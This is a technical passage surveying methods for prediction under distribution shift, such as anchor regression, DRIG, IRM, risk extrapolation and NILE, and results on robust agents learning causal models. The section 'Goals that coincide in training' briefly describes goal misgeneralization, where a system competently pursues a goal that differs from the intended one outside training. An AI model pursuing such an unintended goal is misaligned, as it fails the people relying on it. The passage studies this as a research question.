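The guarantee holds for whatever γ the analyst picks, but the analyst cannot learn from the training data how strong future shifts will be. One interpretation of γ needs no structural model. If X, Y and A are jointly normal with mean zero and A has a single component, the objective equals a percentile of the error across values of the anchor, and γ is the same percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Minimising the 95th percentile corresponds to γ ≈ 3.84.

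Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested this rule on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They predicted the counts from temperature, felt temperature, humidity and wind speed, used the day as the anchor, and measured error on held-out blocks of time. For the 90th percentile of daily error, the best γ was about 2, while the formula gives 2.7. The best γ lowered that percentile by about 10 percent compared with least squares. For the 5th percentile, the best γ was about 0.35, while the formula gives 0.004. They recommend choosing γ by cross-validation on held-out levels of the anchor rather than by the formula, which assumes that future differences between environments resemble past ones. They also advise against letting γ go to infinity, since real shifts tend to change direction as well as strength.

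### Shifts that reach the outcome

Unlike an instrument, an anchor may affect Y directly, and the column space of M then includes movements of Y or of hidden variables.

Suppose the batches in the example move X₁ by ±1 and also move Y directly by ±1. The mean of Y then moves by ±2, and for large γ anchor regression gives X₁ a coefficient of 2, although its causal effect is 1. This coefficient is right for future batches that move X₁ and Y together in the same proportion, and the error stays at 0.75 however far they move. If a later shift moves X₁ alone by 3, the prediction rises by 6 and the outcome by 3. Although X₁ and Y each moved in training, that shift lies outside the column space, which here is a single line in the plane of X₁ and Y.

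Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the same restriction with an anchor that moves X₁ by one unit and a hidden confounder by two units. The guarantee then covers only shifts in which the confounder moves twice as far as X₁. Adding a second anchor that acts on X₁ alone extends the guarantee to every combination of shifts in X₁ and the confounder.

The causal parameter gives no protection against shifts of this kind. In another of the paper's examples, the test shift acts on the hidden confounder, and the causal effect of X on Y is known to be 1. Predicting with that effect gives a larger error than least squares or anchor regression with γ = 5 at every plotted shift size.

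### How environments translate into directions

A label that marks k environments supplies at most k − 1 directions of mean shift. Each environment has one vector of means, and subtracting one of these vectors from the others leaves k − 1 difference vectors. These span at most k − 1 dimensions, and fewer if some are multiples of others. To cover all directions of d predictors through shifts in means, an analyst needs at least d + 1 environments.

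Adding environments has drawbacks. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that anchors for shifts that will never recur make the predictor needlessly conservative. Their bound on sampling error, for a version of the method that weights all environments equally, depends on the number of cases in the smallest environment, so a direction of shift learned from a hospital with few cases is poorly estimated.

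The number of protected directions can depend on how the means are measured. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) state in *Causality-oriented robustness* that with two environments, anchor regression protects against shifts in a two-dimensional subspace. They measure each environment's mean from zero instead of from the other environment's mean, which gives two vectors. The extra direction is real only if zero is known to be the unshifted level of every variable, including Y. If one of the two environments is unshifted, its vector is zero and only one direction remains.

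### Using changes in variance

Environments also differ in how much their variables fluctuate, and anchor regression multiplies only the differences in means. Shen and colleagues built a method, Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), that uses both. It needs a reference environment, 0, whose noise has the smallest second moments in the sense of ≼. (A second moment is an average square or product, so it combines mean and variance.) This condition implies that every b has its lowest error in the reference environment, and an analyst can check it on the observed data. If Rₑ(b) is the error in environment e, and the weights ωₑ add up to one, DRIG minimises

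R₀(b) + γ · Σ ωₑ (Rₑ(b) − R₀(b))

The method is least squares in the reference environment when γ = 0 and on the pooled data when γ = 1.

To describe what DRIG protects against, Shen and colleagues collect the noise and the shift of each environment into one vector, with an entry for each predictor and one for Y. Sₑ is its matrix of second moments. They prove that DRIG has the lowest worst-case risk of any linear predictor over all test environments whose vector v satisfies

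E[vvᵀ] ≼ S₀ + γ · Σ ωₑ (Sₑ − S₀)

The proof is similar to the one for anchor regression because the error of a linear predictor is again a weighted sum of second moments. Raising γ extends the protection only in directions where some environment has larger second moments than the reference.

Suppose the two-variable example has a reference environment with no shift and one further environment that adds independent noise of mean 0 and variance 2 to each of X₁ and X₂. The means are the same in both environments, so anchor regression has nothing to amplify and returns pooled least squares for every γ. With equal weights, the DRIG objective under model A is

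(1 + γ)(1 − b₁)² + (1 − b₁) + (1 + γ)b₂² − b₂ + 1

and its minimum lies at (1 + 0.5/(1 + γ), 0.5/(1 + γ)). At γ = 9 that is (1.05, 0.05). Under model B the same environments produce different data, and DRIG returns (1.05, 1.85). As γ grows, the solutions approach (1, 0) and (1, 2), the two causal parameters. One added environment has covered both directions.

That environment has to disturb the variables separately. If it added the same random number to X₁ and X₂ in each case, the difference in second moments would have rank one, and only equal shifts in both variables would count as seen. Shen and colleagues note that if only X₁ receives the noise, another environment must disturb X₂.

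The DRIG paper uses an example with a single predictor to show how much anchor regression can leave unused. A shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1 has an average square of 1.25, of which the mean accounts for 0.25. With two environments and γ = 5, DRIG covers test shifts with an average square of up to 3.125, while the paper's formula for anchor regression gives a limit of 1.125.

The gap may matter more when there are many predictors and few environments. Shen and colleagues predicted the average heart rate of intensive-care patients from 31 measurements, training on 784 patients from four regions of the United States. The means of four regions can differ along at most three independent directions in this 31-dimensional space. On 67 patients from a Boston hospital, anchor regression did no better than pooled least squares, and DRIG did better than both. This is weak evidence, because the test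 set is one small sample and the four regions did not satisfy the reference condition.

The reference condition can matter in simple cases too. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG and anchor regression coincide when environments differ only in their means, but they assume that one environment has no shift. The original two batches of the example are shifted by +1 and −1, so their second moments are equal and every b has the same error in both. The DRIG penalty is therefore zero, and DRIG returns least squares for every γ, while anchor regression protects against shifts of X₁ of any size. Measuring X₁ and Y from their means in one of the batches changes the shifts to 0 and 2, and DRIG then protects against these shifts too.

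For large γ, DRIG recovers the causal parameter when the environments disturb the predictors in all directions and do not disturb Y or the hidden variables. Its worst-case risk guarantee holds without either condition.

Both guarantees depend on linearity. In a linear model, a shift of 3 has exactly three times the effect of a shift of 1, so environments at ±1 determine what happens at ±3. If the effect of X₁ levelled off beyond the range of the training data, the batches would not reveal it. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* version of the DRIG paper, *Causality-oriented robustness* (Bühlmann, Shen and Taeb, 2025), adds "in linear structural causal models" to the title. In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) observe that such methods had guarantees at finite shift strength only in linear settings,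 and they propose a nonlinear extension.

### Two environments without a structural model

In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) drop the structural equations. They use two environments, neither of which has to be a reference, and assume little beyond finite second moments of X and Y. The relation between X and Y may be nonlinear or may differ between the two environments, and only the predictor is linear in its coefficients.

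Their argument starts from the fact that the error of a linear predictor depends on the data only through the second moments of X and Y jointly. Let M₁ and M₂ be the two matrices of these moments (no relation to the shift matrix M), and let G be the difference between their blocks for X. Let b° be a coefficient vector at which the difference between the two errors, R₁(b) − R₂(b), is stationary. G can have negative eigenvalues, because one environment may vary more in X₁ and the other in X₂. Replacing every eigenvalue with its absolute value gives a matrix G⁺, and from it a penalty that is never negative:

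D(b) = (b − b°)ᵀ G⁺ (b − b°)

The set of test distributions at strength γ contains every distribution of X and Y whose second-moment matrix is, in the sense of ≼, at most

½(M₁ + M₂) + (γ/2) · M⁺

where M⁺ is the matrix of second moments that corresponds to D. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk over this set is exactly

½(R₁(b) + R₂(b)) + (γ/2) · D(b)

The upper bound follows from the definition of the set, and a distribution whose second moments equal the limit attains it. The minimiser has a closed form. In this parametrisation, γ = 0 gives pooled least squares, and the solution approaches b° as γ grows.

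In one example, X₁ affects Y and Y affects X₂ in the first environment, while in the second both X₁ and X₂ affect Y through a logarithm. No single causal parameter exists, but the method still has a limit, (1.27, −0.19), and the risk formula holds along the whole path. In another example, the second environment shifts Y as well as both predictors, and the limit is (0.44, −0.92), although the causal coefficients are (1, 0). The limit equals the causal parameter if G has full rank, the mean of Y given its direct causes is the same linear function in every environment, and the average product of each predictor with the causal residual is the same in every environment.

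Berarducci and colleagues also compare their estimator with anchor regression on two environments, one that shifts the mean and variance of X₁ and one that shifts those of X₂. Their estimator moves towards the causal coefficients as γ grows. Anchor regression does not, because with a two-valued environment label it requires only that the mean residuals agree, which gives one equation for two coefficients.

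The assumptions were needed. In anchor regression and DRIG, the analyst bounds the shifts, and the structural model determines how Y responds to them. Here the bound applies to the joint moments of X and Y, so it already restricts how Y may respond. Since D(b°) is zero, the error of b° under every distribution in the set, for every γ, is no larger than its average over the two training environments. So the set excludes, for every γ, any test environment in which the effect of X₁ levels off and b° begins to fail. It also excludes an environment that moves X₂ when only the variation in X₁ differed between the training environments. An analyst who has only test inputs cannot tell whether a new environment belongs to the set.

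The set can even exclude an environment from the training data. Suppose one environment in the example is unshifted and the other adds separate noise terms, each of variance 2, to X₁ and Y. Then b° = (1, 0) is a stationary point, with errors of 1 and 3, averaging 2. The noisier environment lies outside the set for every γ, because M⁺ contains only the part of the change in Y that goes with a change in X. DRIG, with environment 0 as its reference and equal weights, includes that environment from γ = 2 upward, since its bound also covers noise in Y.

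## The same limit for classifiers and for decision-making agents, 2020 to 2026

Anchor regression and its successors work on measured variables. An image classifier receives pixels instead, and what changes from one camera or hospital to the next is an unknown function of those pixels. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for such data. IRM searches for features of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Among these, it chooses the features that give the lowest average error. The requirement of a shared optimal classifier is meant to exclude features whose relation to the label is unstable.

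### How many environments an invariant classifier needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, checked this hope in a model simple enough for exact answers. The label Y is +1 or −1, with probabilities that never change. Given Y, the features are independent and normally distributed, and they fall into two groups:

invariant features: mean Y·μ_c, variance σ_c²

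environmental features: mean Y·μ_e, variance σ_e²

The values μ_c and σ_c are the same in every environment e, while μ_e and σ_e vary with e. An environmental feature can therefore indicate Y = +1 in one hospital and Y = −1 in another. The analyst sees all the features mixed together by a function that loses no information, and does not know which are which. Let d be the number of environmental features and E the number of training environments, each with unlimited data.

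Suppose the mixing function is linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if E is larger than d, then, apart from exceptional parameter values, linear features that pass IRM's test and help with prediction never depend on the environmental ones. If E is at most d and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some features that pass the test include environmental ones and give a lower training error than the invariant features alone, so IRM selects a classifier that depends on environmental features.

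The threshold comes from counting equations. Take a weighted sum of the environmental features, with weights a. Its mean is Y·aᵀμ_e and its variance is |a|²σ_e², so the best classifier multiplies it by

2aᵀμ_e / (|a|²σ_e²)

The sum passes the test if this number is the same in every environment, so aᵀμ_e/σ_e² in each later environment must equal its value in the first. Each environment after the first therefore adds one linear equation for a and removes one direction in which a can point. With d weights and E − 1 independent equations, d + 1 − E directions are left, and none are left once E reaches d + 1. Anchor regression needs the same number of environments to cover d predictors through shifts in their means. The proof also rules out sums that mix environmental and invariant features, under mild conditions on the means and variances.

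A small example shows the effect of the remaining directions. Let u be an invariant feature with mean Y, and v₁ and v₂ environmental features. All three have variance 1, and the two labels are equally common. The means of v₁ and v₂ are 2Y and 0 in the first training environment, and 0 and 2Y in the second. The sum v₁ + v₂ has mean 2Y in both environments, so it passes the test. IRM's best linear classifier predicts the sign of u + v₁ + v₂ and misclassifies 4.2 percent of training cases, compared with 15.9 percent for a classifier that uses only u. Ordinary logistic regression on the pooled data gives the same classifier as IRM.

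If a new environment has means 10Y and −8Y, the sum v₁ + v₂ still has mean 2Y and the error stays at 4.2 percent. The two training environments differ by equal and opposite changes in the means of v₁ and v₂, and the classifier's error stays the same after any such change, however large. If the new means are −Y and −Y, the sum has mean −2Y and the error is 71.8 percent.

Replacing IRM's criterion with another cannot fix this, because a second model produces the same training data. Call the model above C and the second model D. In D, the sum v₁ + v₂ is the invariant feature, while u and the difference v₁ − v₂ are environmental. The relation between u and Y happened to be the same in both training environments. After rescaling, D satisfies all the conditions that Rosenfeld and colleagues impose.

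At test time, each model changes one of its environmental features. Under C, the mean of v₁ + v₂ becomes −2Y while u keeps its mean of Y. Under D, the mean of u becomes −Y while v₁ + v₂ keeps its mean of 2Y. In both, v₁ − v₂ has mean zero. The inputs then have the same distribution under C and D, but every label is reversed, so a classifier that is wrong on a fraction p of cases under C is wrong on a fraction 1 − p under D.

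| Classifier uses | Training error | Test error if C is true | Test error if D is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| v₁ + v₂ | 7.9% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| u + v₁ + v₂ (IRM) | 4.2% | 71.8% | 28.2% |

The test errors in every row add up to 100 percent, so any classifier, whatever method produced it, is no better than a coin flip under one of the two models. Unlabelled test inputs do not help. The second row also illustrates another theorem from the IRM paper, which gives conditions under which a classifier that uses only environmental features beats the best invariant classifier in training. A third training environment in which v₁ and v₂ both have mean −Y would rule out D.

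Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran IRM on simulated data with three invariant and six environmental features. Invariant features alone gave an accuracy of 71.9 percent, and environmental features gave almost perfect accuracy until the test reversed their relation to the label. With up to six environments, IRM generally did about as well as plain training and failed under the reversal, though in some of the five runs it found the invariant classifier with six. With seven or more, it came close to the invariant classifier. These results favor IRM, because training often gave the same solution as plain training until the researchers tuned the penalty and learning rate.

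In practice d is unknown. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than environments, so the second half of the theorem probably applies.

### Nonlinear features

When the mixing function is nonlinear, having enough training environments no longer ensures that IRM finds the invariant classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues build a classifier that uses only invariant features when the environmental features lie near one of their training means, and all features everywhere else. It matches the invariant classifier on nearly all the training data. For d = 1,000 and one choice of the constant that defines "near", their bound implies that the two differ on fewer than 3 training cases in 10¹⁴. IRM's penalty for violating invariance is then almost zero.

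In a new environment whose means are far from all the training means, nearly every case falls in the region where the classifier uses all features, so it behaves like a classifier produced by plain training. If the relation between the environmental features and the label has also reversed strongly enough, its error can exceed 97 percent. The theorem proves that such a classifier exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Even so, the IRM objective barely penalizes it, and no realistic sample would contain a case that exposes it.

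Ben-David and colleagues found the same difficulty in domain adaptation, where the labelled data leave part of the input space empty. Adding environments helps only as far as they cover the empty part, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that plain training could be expected to do just as well once the space is covered.

### Extrapolating from differences in risk

IRM requires the best classifier to agree across environments. A simpler idea is to require the errors to agree. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, start from an older method, group distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the largest error over all mixtures of the training distributions. Since the error on a mixture is an average of the training errors, the worst mixture is always a single training environment. Risk extrapolation also permits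 weights below zero, as long as they add up to one. With m environments and a lowest permitted weight of λ, where λ is negative, the quantity to minimise is

(1 − mλ) · (largest training error) + λ · (sum of all training errors)

For two environments and λ = −1, this is twice the larger error minus the smaller. A more negative λ penalises the difference between the errors more, and in the limit they have to be equal. The version that worked best in the experiments adds the variance of the training errors as a penalty.

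Two training distributions can be pictured as two points, and risk extrapolation covers a stretch of the line through them. With m environments, it covers part of a flat region of at most m − 1 dimensions. Suppose the two-variable example from the earlier sections has one environment with no shift and another that adds noise of variance 2 to X₁ alone. A weight of 5 on the noisy environment and −4 on the other gives the error that noise of variance 10 would produce. Risk extrapolation therefore pushes the coefficient of X₁ towards its causal value of 1 as λ becomes more negative. The coefficient of X₂ stays at its least-squares value of 0.5 under both model A and model B, because X₂ contributes nothing to the difference in errors.

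In the original version of the example, where X₁ shifts by +1 and −1, the method does not even protect against shifts in X₁. Like DRIG, it finds no difference in errors and returns the least-squares solution.

Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, a prediction rule with equal error in every environment must use the causal coefficients if, for each predictor, three environments fix it at three different values. The analyst must also observe all causes of Y, and no environment may interfere with Y itself. Three values are needed because a wrong rule's squared error is a quadratic function of the value at which the predictor is fixed, so it can be equal at two values, such as the shifts of +1 and −1, but not at three. Because the theorem requires interventions on every predictor, it does not cover cases where some direction of shift is missing from training.

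The method's best-known success also involves a direction of shift seen in training. In Colored MNIST, a benchmark that Arjovsky and colleagues devised, the task is to sort handwritten digits, each colored red or green, into two classes. Green digits belong to the second class 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other and 10 percent at test. Plain training reached a test accuracy of 17.1 percent, the variance penalty 68.7 percent and IRM 66.9 percent, where 75 percent is the best possible, though some of these figures came from tuning on the test set. The shift at test is large, but the test environment lies on the line through the two training environments, since weights of 8 on the first and −7 on the second give 8 × 80 − 7 × 90 = 10 percent.

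On four standard DomainBed benchmarks, where most test environments are new kinds of images, such as sketches instead of photographs, the variance penalty, IRM and plain training scored within about one and a half points of one another. A possible reason is that a new kind of image need not lie on a line through the old ones, though benchmark scores cannot establish this as the cause. The variance penalty aims for equal errors across environments, which is the wrong target when the outcome is noisier in some environments than in others. Krueger and colleagues report that it performs poorly in that case and that IRM does better.

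### Learning from one new environment after another

In all the results above, the test happens once. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, modeled testing as a repeated game. They noticed that the one-round game with negative weights also reduces to a choice among finitely many cases, one for each training environment, so it doesn't explain why extrapolation should be harder than interpolation.

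In each round of their game, the learner chooses parameters, an opponent chooses weights on a fixed list of environments, and the learner incurs the resulting error. The learner's regret is its total error over all rounds minus the total error of the best single predictor chosen in hindsight. Agarwal and Zhang's regret instead compares with the best predictor for each distribution separately, a stricter standard. The opponent interpolates if the weights must be zero or more, and extrapolates if some may be negative.

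Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that extrapolation is exponentially harder computationally than interpolation, and that choosing well against every permitted extrapolation is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known or expected. But the learner does not need to see many more environments to extrapolate than to interpolate. Without further assumptions, plain training on everything seen so far, or a version of it with added noise, achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret in both games.

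This result is consistent with the lower bound for models A and B. The opponent can only reweight environments on its list, so it can't move X₂ unless one of them does. If one does, the learner sees the outcomes after a round in which X₂ moves and can correct its coefficient. The lower bound of v² then applies to the first such round, and that round's share of the average shrinks as the rounds go on. A low average doesn't protect someone who must rely on the predictor the first time X₂ moves.

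Classifiers can also handle a change in the relation between inputs and labels without seeing new labels, if the analyst knows something about the form of the change. In *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, Goddard and Xiang (2026) note that, without assumptions linking the environments, no classifier trained on some of them is guaranteed an error close to the best possible in another. They then assume that some effect of the label depends on the label in the same way everywhere. Suppose that in every environment, among cases with a given value of X₁, another variable X₂ averages 4 when the label is "yes" and 1 when it is "no". If X₂ averages 1.9 among such cases in the new environment, then 30 percent of them must be "yes", because 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9. In models C and D the analyst does not know which feature keeps its relation to the label.

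### What an agent must know to cope with every shift

Prediction is one kind of decision. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what any decision-maker must know to do well under a wide range of shifts. Their environment is a set of variables, each with finitely many values and a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. The set contains every common cause, including those the agent never observes. The agent sees some of the variables, makes a decision D and receives a utility that depends on D and on the variables. Its regret, δ, is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of its own. Like distribution generalization as Christiansen and colleagues define it, regret measures performance against the best possible under the true model.

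The result covers only tasks that meet two assumptions. First, the decision must not affect the variables that determine the utility. This includes classification and regression but excludes a robot whose movements change the situation it faces next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, but they do not prove it. Second, the best policy must depend on the distribution of the variables, because otherwise an agent could do well under every shift while knowing nothing about that distribution.

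The set of shifts is large and contains local interventions on any variable, seen or hidden, and all random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes the value of one variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for example by fixing it, adding a constant or swapping 0 and 1. Some shifts also hide inputs from the agent. The agent is told which shift has occurred, so it cannot fail merely by not noticing the shift.

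Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent is optimal under every shift in this set, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the utility. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as those where one variable alters only the variance of another and never the expected utility. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, its policies determine the probabilities up to an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and some weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret policies for all these shifts.

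The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's choices. Suppose two variables X and Y are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they agree in 90 percent of cases. Decision 1 gives a reward of 1 if Y = 1 and 0 otherwise, and decision 0 always gives 0.7. Suppose also that X causes Y, and that an experimenter who can observe only the agent's decisions wants to learn p, the probability that Y = 1 after an intervention fixes X at 1.

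To find p, the experimenter considers a mixture that fixes X at 1 with probability q and fixes Y at 0 otherwise. Decision 1 then has an average reward of qp, so an optimal agent switches from decision 0 to decision 1 at q = 0.7/p. If it switches at q = 7/9, then p = 0.9. Using a similar mixture with X fixed at 0, the experimenter finds that the probability of Y = 1 is then 0.1. Because the two probabilities differ, X must influence Y. If the agent's regret may be as large as 0.05, a switch at 7/9 shows only that p lies within about 0.064 of 0.9.

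The claim that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model means that the agent's policy, taken over all the shifts, contains the same information as the model, and that someone who knows the utility function can extract the model from the policy. The theorem does not require the agent to have an internal component that looks like a causal graph.

### When the training data leave the causal model open

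The theorem also implies a limit on agents. If two causal models fit the training data equally well, an agent trained on those data has the same policy whichever model is true. If its regret were at most δ under both models for every shift in the set, the reconstruction would return one approximate model close to both, so the two models could differ by at most twice the reconstruction error. If they differ by more, the agent's regret exceeds δ for some shift under at least one of them. When δ = 0, this holds for any difference between the models.

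In the example, X and Y agree 90 percent of the time in the training data, which could equally well come from a model in which X causes Y or one in which Y causes X. After an intervention fixes X at 1, the probability of Y = 1 is 0.9 if X causes Y, but only 0.5 if Y causes X. Decision 1 is therefore 0.2 better than decision 0 in the first case and 0.2 worse in the second. An agent that takes decision 1 with probability r has a regret of 0.2(1 − r) in the first case and 0.2r in the second. These add up to 0.2, so the regret is at least 0.1 in one of the cases, even though the agent knows exactly what the intervention did.

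Richens and Everitt draw this conclusion for transfer learning, where a model trained on some sources must work on other targets, and say this task contains a hidden causal discovery problem. They note that unlabelled inputs from the targets can in principle solve that problem. In the example, a shift that fixes Y at 1 changes the distribution of X only if Y causes X. Unlabelled data did not help with models A and B because Y does not affect the inputs in either.

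The theorem assumes an agent that withstands all local interventions on all variables, including the hidden ones, so it does not imply that every guarantee under shift requires the full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would reveal less of the model, but leave how much less to future work. Anchor regression already provides one answer in the linear setting, since its guarantee for seen directions does not require the causal coefficients.

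Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward, where patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects, and the doctor cannot experiment on them. To assess their risks well whatever the treatment, the doctor needs to know how it affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. If the doctor only ever met one kind of treatment, much less knowledge would be needed.

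### Goals that coincide in training

Richens and Everitt take the utility function as given. When a system learns its goal from examples, the training data can also fail to determine the goal. AI safety researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Two goals that lead to the same action in every training situation produce the same training data, so they are observationally equivalent in the same way as models A and B. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example that shows how many alternatives can remain. A function assigns one of 19 outputs to each of 19 inputs, and the learner has seen that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule f₁(x) = x fits. So does f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with remainders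 taken after division by 19, but f₁ sends 0 to 0 and f₂ sends 0 to 9. In total, 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible outputs for 0. The same count applies to goals if the inputs are situations and the outputs are the actions that a goal leads to.

Ebtekar and colleagues add that experience with earlier tasks alone can't settle the choice, because predicting the next task from previous ones is a problem of the same kind. A learner needs some preference among rules that does not come from the data, and they favour rules that a short program can compute from the information already available. If such a learner gives a rule an initial weight w, its total logarithmic loss over any sequence exceeds that rule's loss by at most log(1/w). But this bound applies only to the total. If f₂ is the true rule and has a weight of one in a million,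 while nearly all the remaining weight is on f₁, the learner can incur the entire excess loss of roughly 20 bits on the first input where the two rules differ.

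## Assumptions that restore a guarantee

In causal prediction, an assumption about how X and Y are generated gives a reason to prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers have proposed several such assumptions since 2020. Some let a predictor extrapolate beyond a variable's training range, provided that variable shifted at all across the training environments. A few address shifts in directions that never occurred in training.

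### Beyond the training range

Suppose the outcome follows Y = f(X) + ξ, where the causal function f may be curved. According to Christiansen and colleagues, a guarantee for test values of X outside the training support (the region of values that X can take in training) then depends on two conditions. The training data must determine f on the support, which usually requires instruments if there is hidden confounding. The values of f on the support must also determine its values everywhere else. Under these conditions, distribution generalization holds for a broad class of interventions on X, however far they move it (Proposition 4.4). The class includes shifts, which leave the hidden variables' influence on X unchanged. It also includes any set of interventions in which at least one removes this influence, as when an experimenter sets X at random.

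The second condition is that any two candidate functions that agree on the support must agree everywhere. Straight lines satisfy this because two points determine a line, and quadratic curves do because three points determine a quadratic. The condition also holds for differentiable functions that continue in a straight line beyond the edge of the support. It fails for the class of all continuous functions, and Proposition 4.7 shows that no predictor has a guarantee outside the support for that class.

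These shape restrictions do not help with X₂ in the two-variable example, where models A and B are both linear and the first condition fails.

A milder assumption limits only the steepness of f. Suppose no candidate function has a slope above K, and no test value of X lies farther than δ from the nearest training value. Let f* be a predictor from the same class that agrees with f on the support. Moving away from a point where they agree, each function can rise or fall by at most δK, so they differ by at most 2δK at any test value. The test error of f* is therefore

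E[(f(X) − f*(X) + ξ)²] ≤ (2δK)² + 2 · 2δK · √Var(ξ) + Var(ξ)

where the middle term comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If at least one intervention cuts the influence of the hidden variables on X, the lowest attainable worst-case risk is Var(ξ), the risk of the causal function. The worst-case risk of f* exceeds it by at most

4δ²K² + 4δK√Var(ξ)

which is Proposition 4.5. With K = 1 and Var(ξ) = 1, the bound is 8 at δ = 1 and 48 at δ = 3, compared with an unavoidable error of 1. If every intervention cuts the confounding, the second term disappears and the bounds fall to 4 and 36. For shifts, which preserve the confounding, Proposition 4.6 gives 12δ²K² + 32δK√Var(ξ) for a predictor that is optimal under the true model. That is 44 at δ = 1 and 204 at δ = 3.

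Bounds of this size are of little use far from the training data. The analyst can improve on Proposition 4.5 by choosing the extension of f carefully. With a single predictor, holding f* at its value at the nearest training point keeps it within δK of f instead of 2δK, which lowers the bounds from 8 and 48 to 3 and 15. All these figures depend on K. If the slope beyond the training range can reach 5 instead of 1, the bound of 8 becomes 120.

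Christiansen and colleagues also based a method, NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator), on the straight-line assumption. It takes one predictor X and one instrument A. Between the lowest and highest training values of X, it represents f as a spline, a smooth curve built as a weighted sum of k fixed functions. Beyond that range, the curve continues as a straight line with the slope it has at the nearest end. Estimating the k weights requires k instruments, which NILE creates by applying k different nonlinear functions to A. This works only if A takes many values. A two-valued batch label can't supply the instruments, because any function of it also takes at most two values.

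NILE then minimises the sum of squared residuals, plus λ times the part of that sum explained by functions of A, plus a penalty on curvature. Apart from the curvature penalty, the objective has the form of anchor regression, with λ in place of γ − 1. NILE uses the smallest λ for which a test at the 5 percent level no longer detects a link between A and the residual. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, NILE's worst-case risk approaches the lowest attainable worst-case risk if the true f belongs to the spline class and the transformed instruments satisfy a rank condition.

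The simulations had 200 cases each and set X to values up to about twice its training range. When the instrument and the confounder were both reasonably strong, NILE had a lower worst-case error at these values than ordinary regression with the same straight-line extension. It also had a lower worst-case error than a nonparametric instrumental-variable method, which did slightly better inside the training range. The simulated causal functions were all straight beyond the middle 90 percent of the X values, so these results test the estimator but not the straight-line assumption. If f instead has slope 1 up to the edge of the training range at X = 1 and levels off just beyond it, NILE predicts about 4 at X = 4, where f is about 1, which adds about 9 to the squared error.

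### Beyond the training actions

A straight-line continuation in X makes sense for a temperature but not for the pixels of an image. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, place the linearity one step earlier, in the effect of actions on hidden variables. Writing L for the hidden variables and A for the actions, their model is

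L = MA + V

X = g(L)

Y = h(L) + U

The functions g and h may be nonlinear, and g loses no information. U and V are noise terms that may be correlated with each other but are independent of A. The task is to predict the average of Y after an action outside the training range, such as a dose of 4 when training doses ranged from −1 to 1.

Regressing Y on A can't do this, because two models can agree on the average of Y at every training dose and disagree at doses outside the training range. The solution uses V, and is easiest to follow when L is observed and M = 1. Regressing L on A recovers M, and subtracting MA from L gives V. Among cases with the same V, the confounding is the same on average, so differences in the average of Y reflect differences in h(L). Cases with V near 3 cover values of L from 2 to 4, and cases with V near 4 cover 3 to 5. These ranges overlap, so the analyst can join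 the pieces of h estimated on each, and can recover h everywhere if V can take any value. The prediction for a dose of 4 is the average of h(4 + V) over the training distribution of V.

This argument assumes unlimited data. If V is standard normal, fewer than 14 in 10,000 training cases have a value of L of 4 or more, and half of the average depends on these cases.

When L is hidden, the method learns an encoder, a function that turns X into a short code, and requires the average code to be linear in A. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that this recovers L up to a change of scale, origin and axes, which is enough for the prediction. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) points out that the model allows no noise in the step from L to X, and proposes an approach that allows it.

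The assumption fails when an action saturates. If doses above 1 have no further effect, L stays near 1 at a dose of 4, but the method predicts a value near 4. M must also satisfy the rank condition. The method can predict the effect of much stronger actions, but not the effect of a shift in a direction that no action moved in training.

In *Boosted Control Functions*, Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023) drop the rank condition. Their model is X = MA + V and Y = f(X) + U, where the predictors X are observed and M can have any rank. The data may then not determine f, so they instead look for the predictor with the lowest error among those whose residual keeps the same distribution when the distribution of A changes.

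In the two-variable example with normal noise, that predictor is X₁ + 0.5X₂, the limit of anchor regression for large γ. The X₂ term helps because the batches never moved X₂, so X₂ still carries information about the hidden confounder. As with anchor regression, the analyst does not have to choose between A and B, but test shifts must stay in the column space of M. For a shift outside that space, such as a rise of 10 in X₂, the error is 25.75 under A and 225.75 under B. Gnecco and colleagues extend the guarantee of anchor regression to nonlinear f, but for test values outside the training support they again need a function class that extrapolates in a known way. On California house price data, they report that their estimator withstood unseen shifts better than standard methods and was about as accurate otherwise.

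### Few causes

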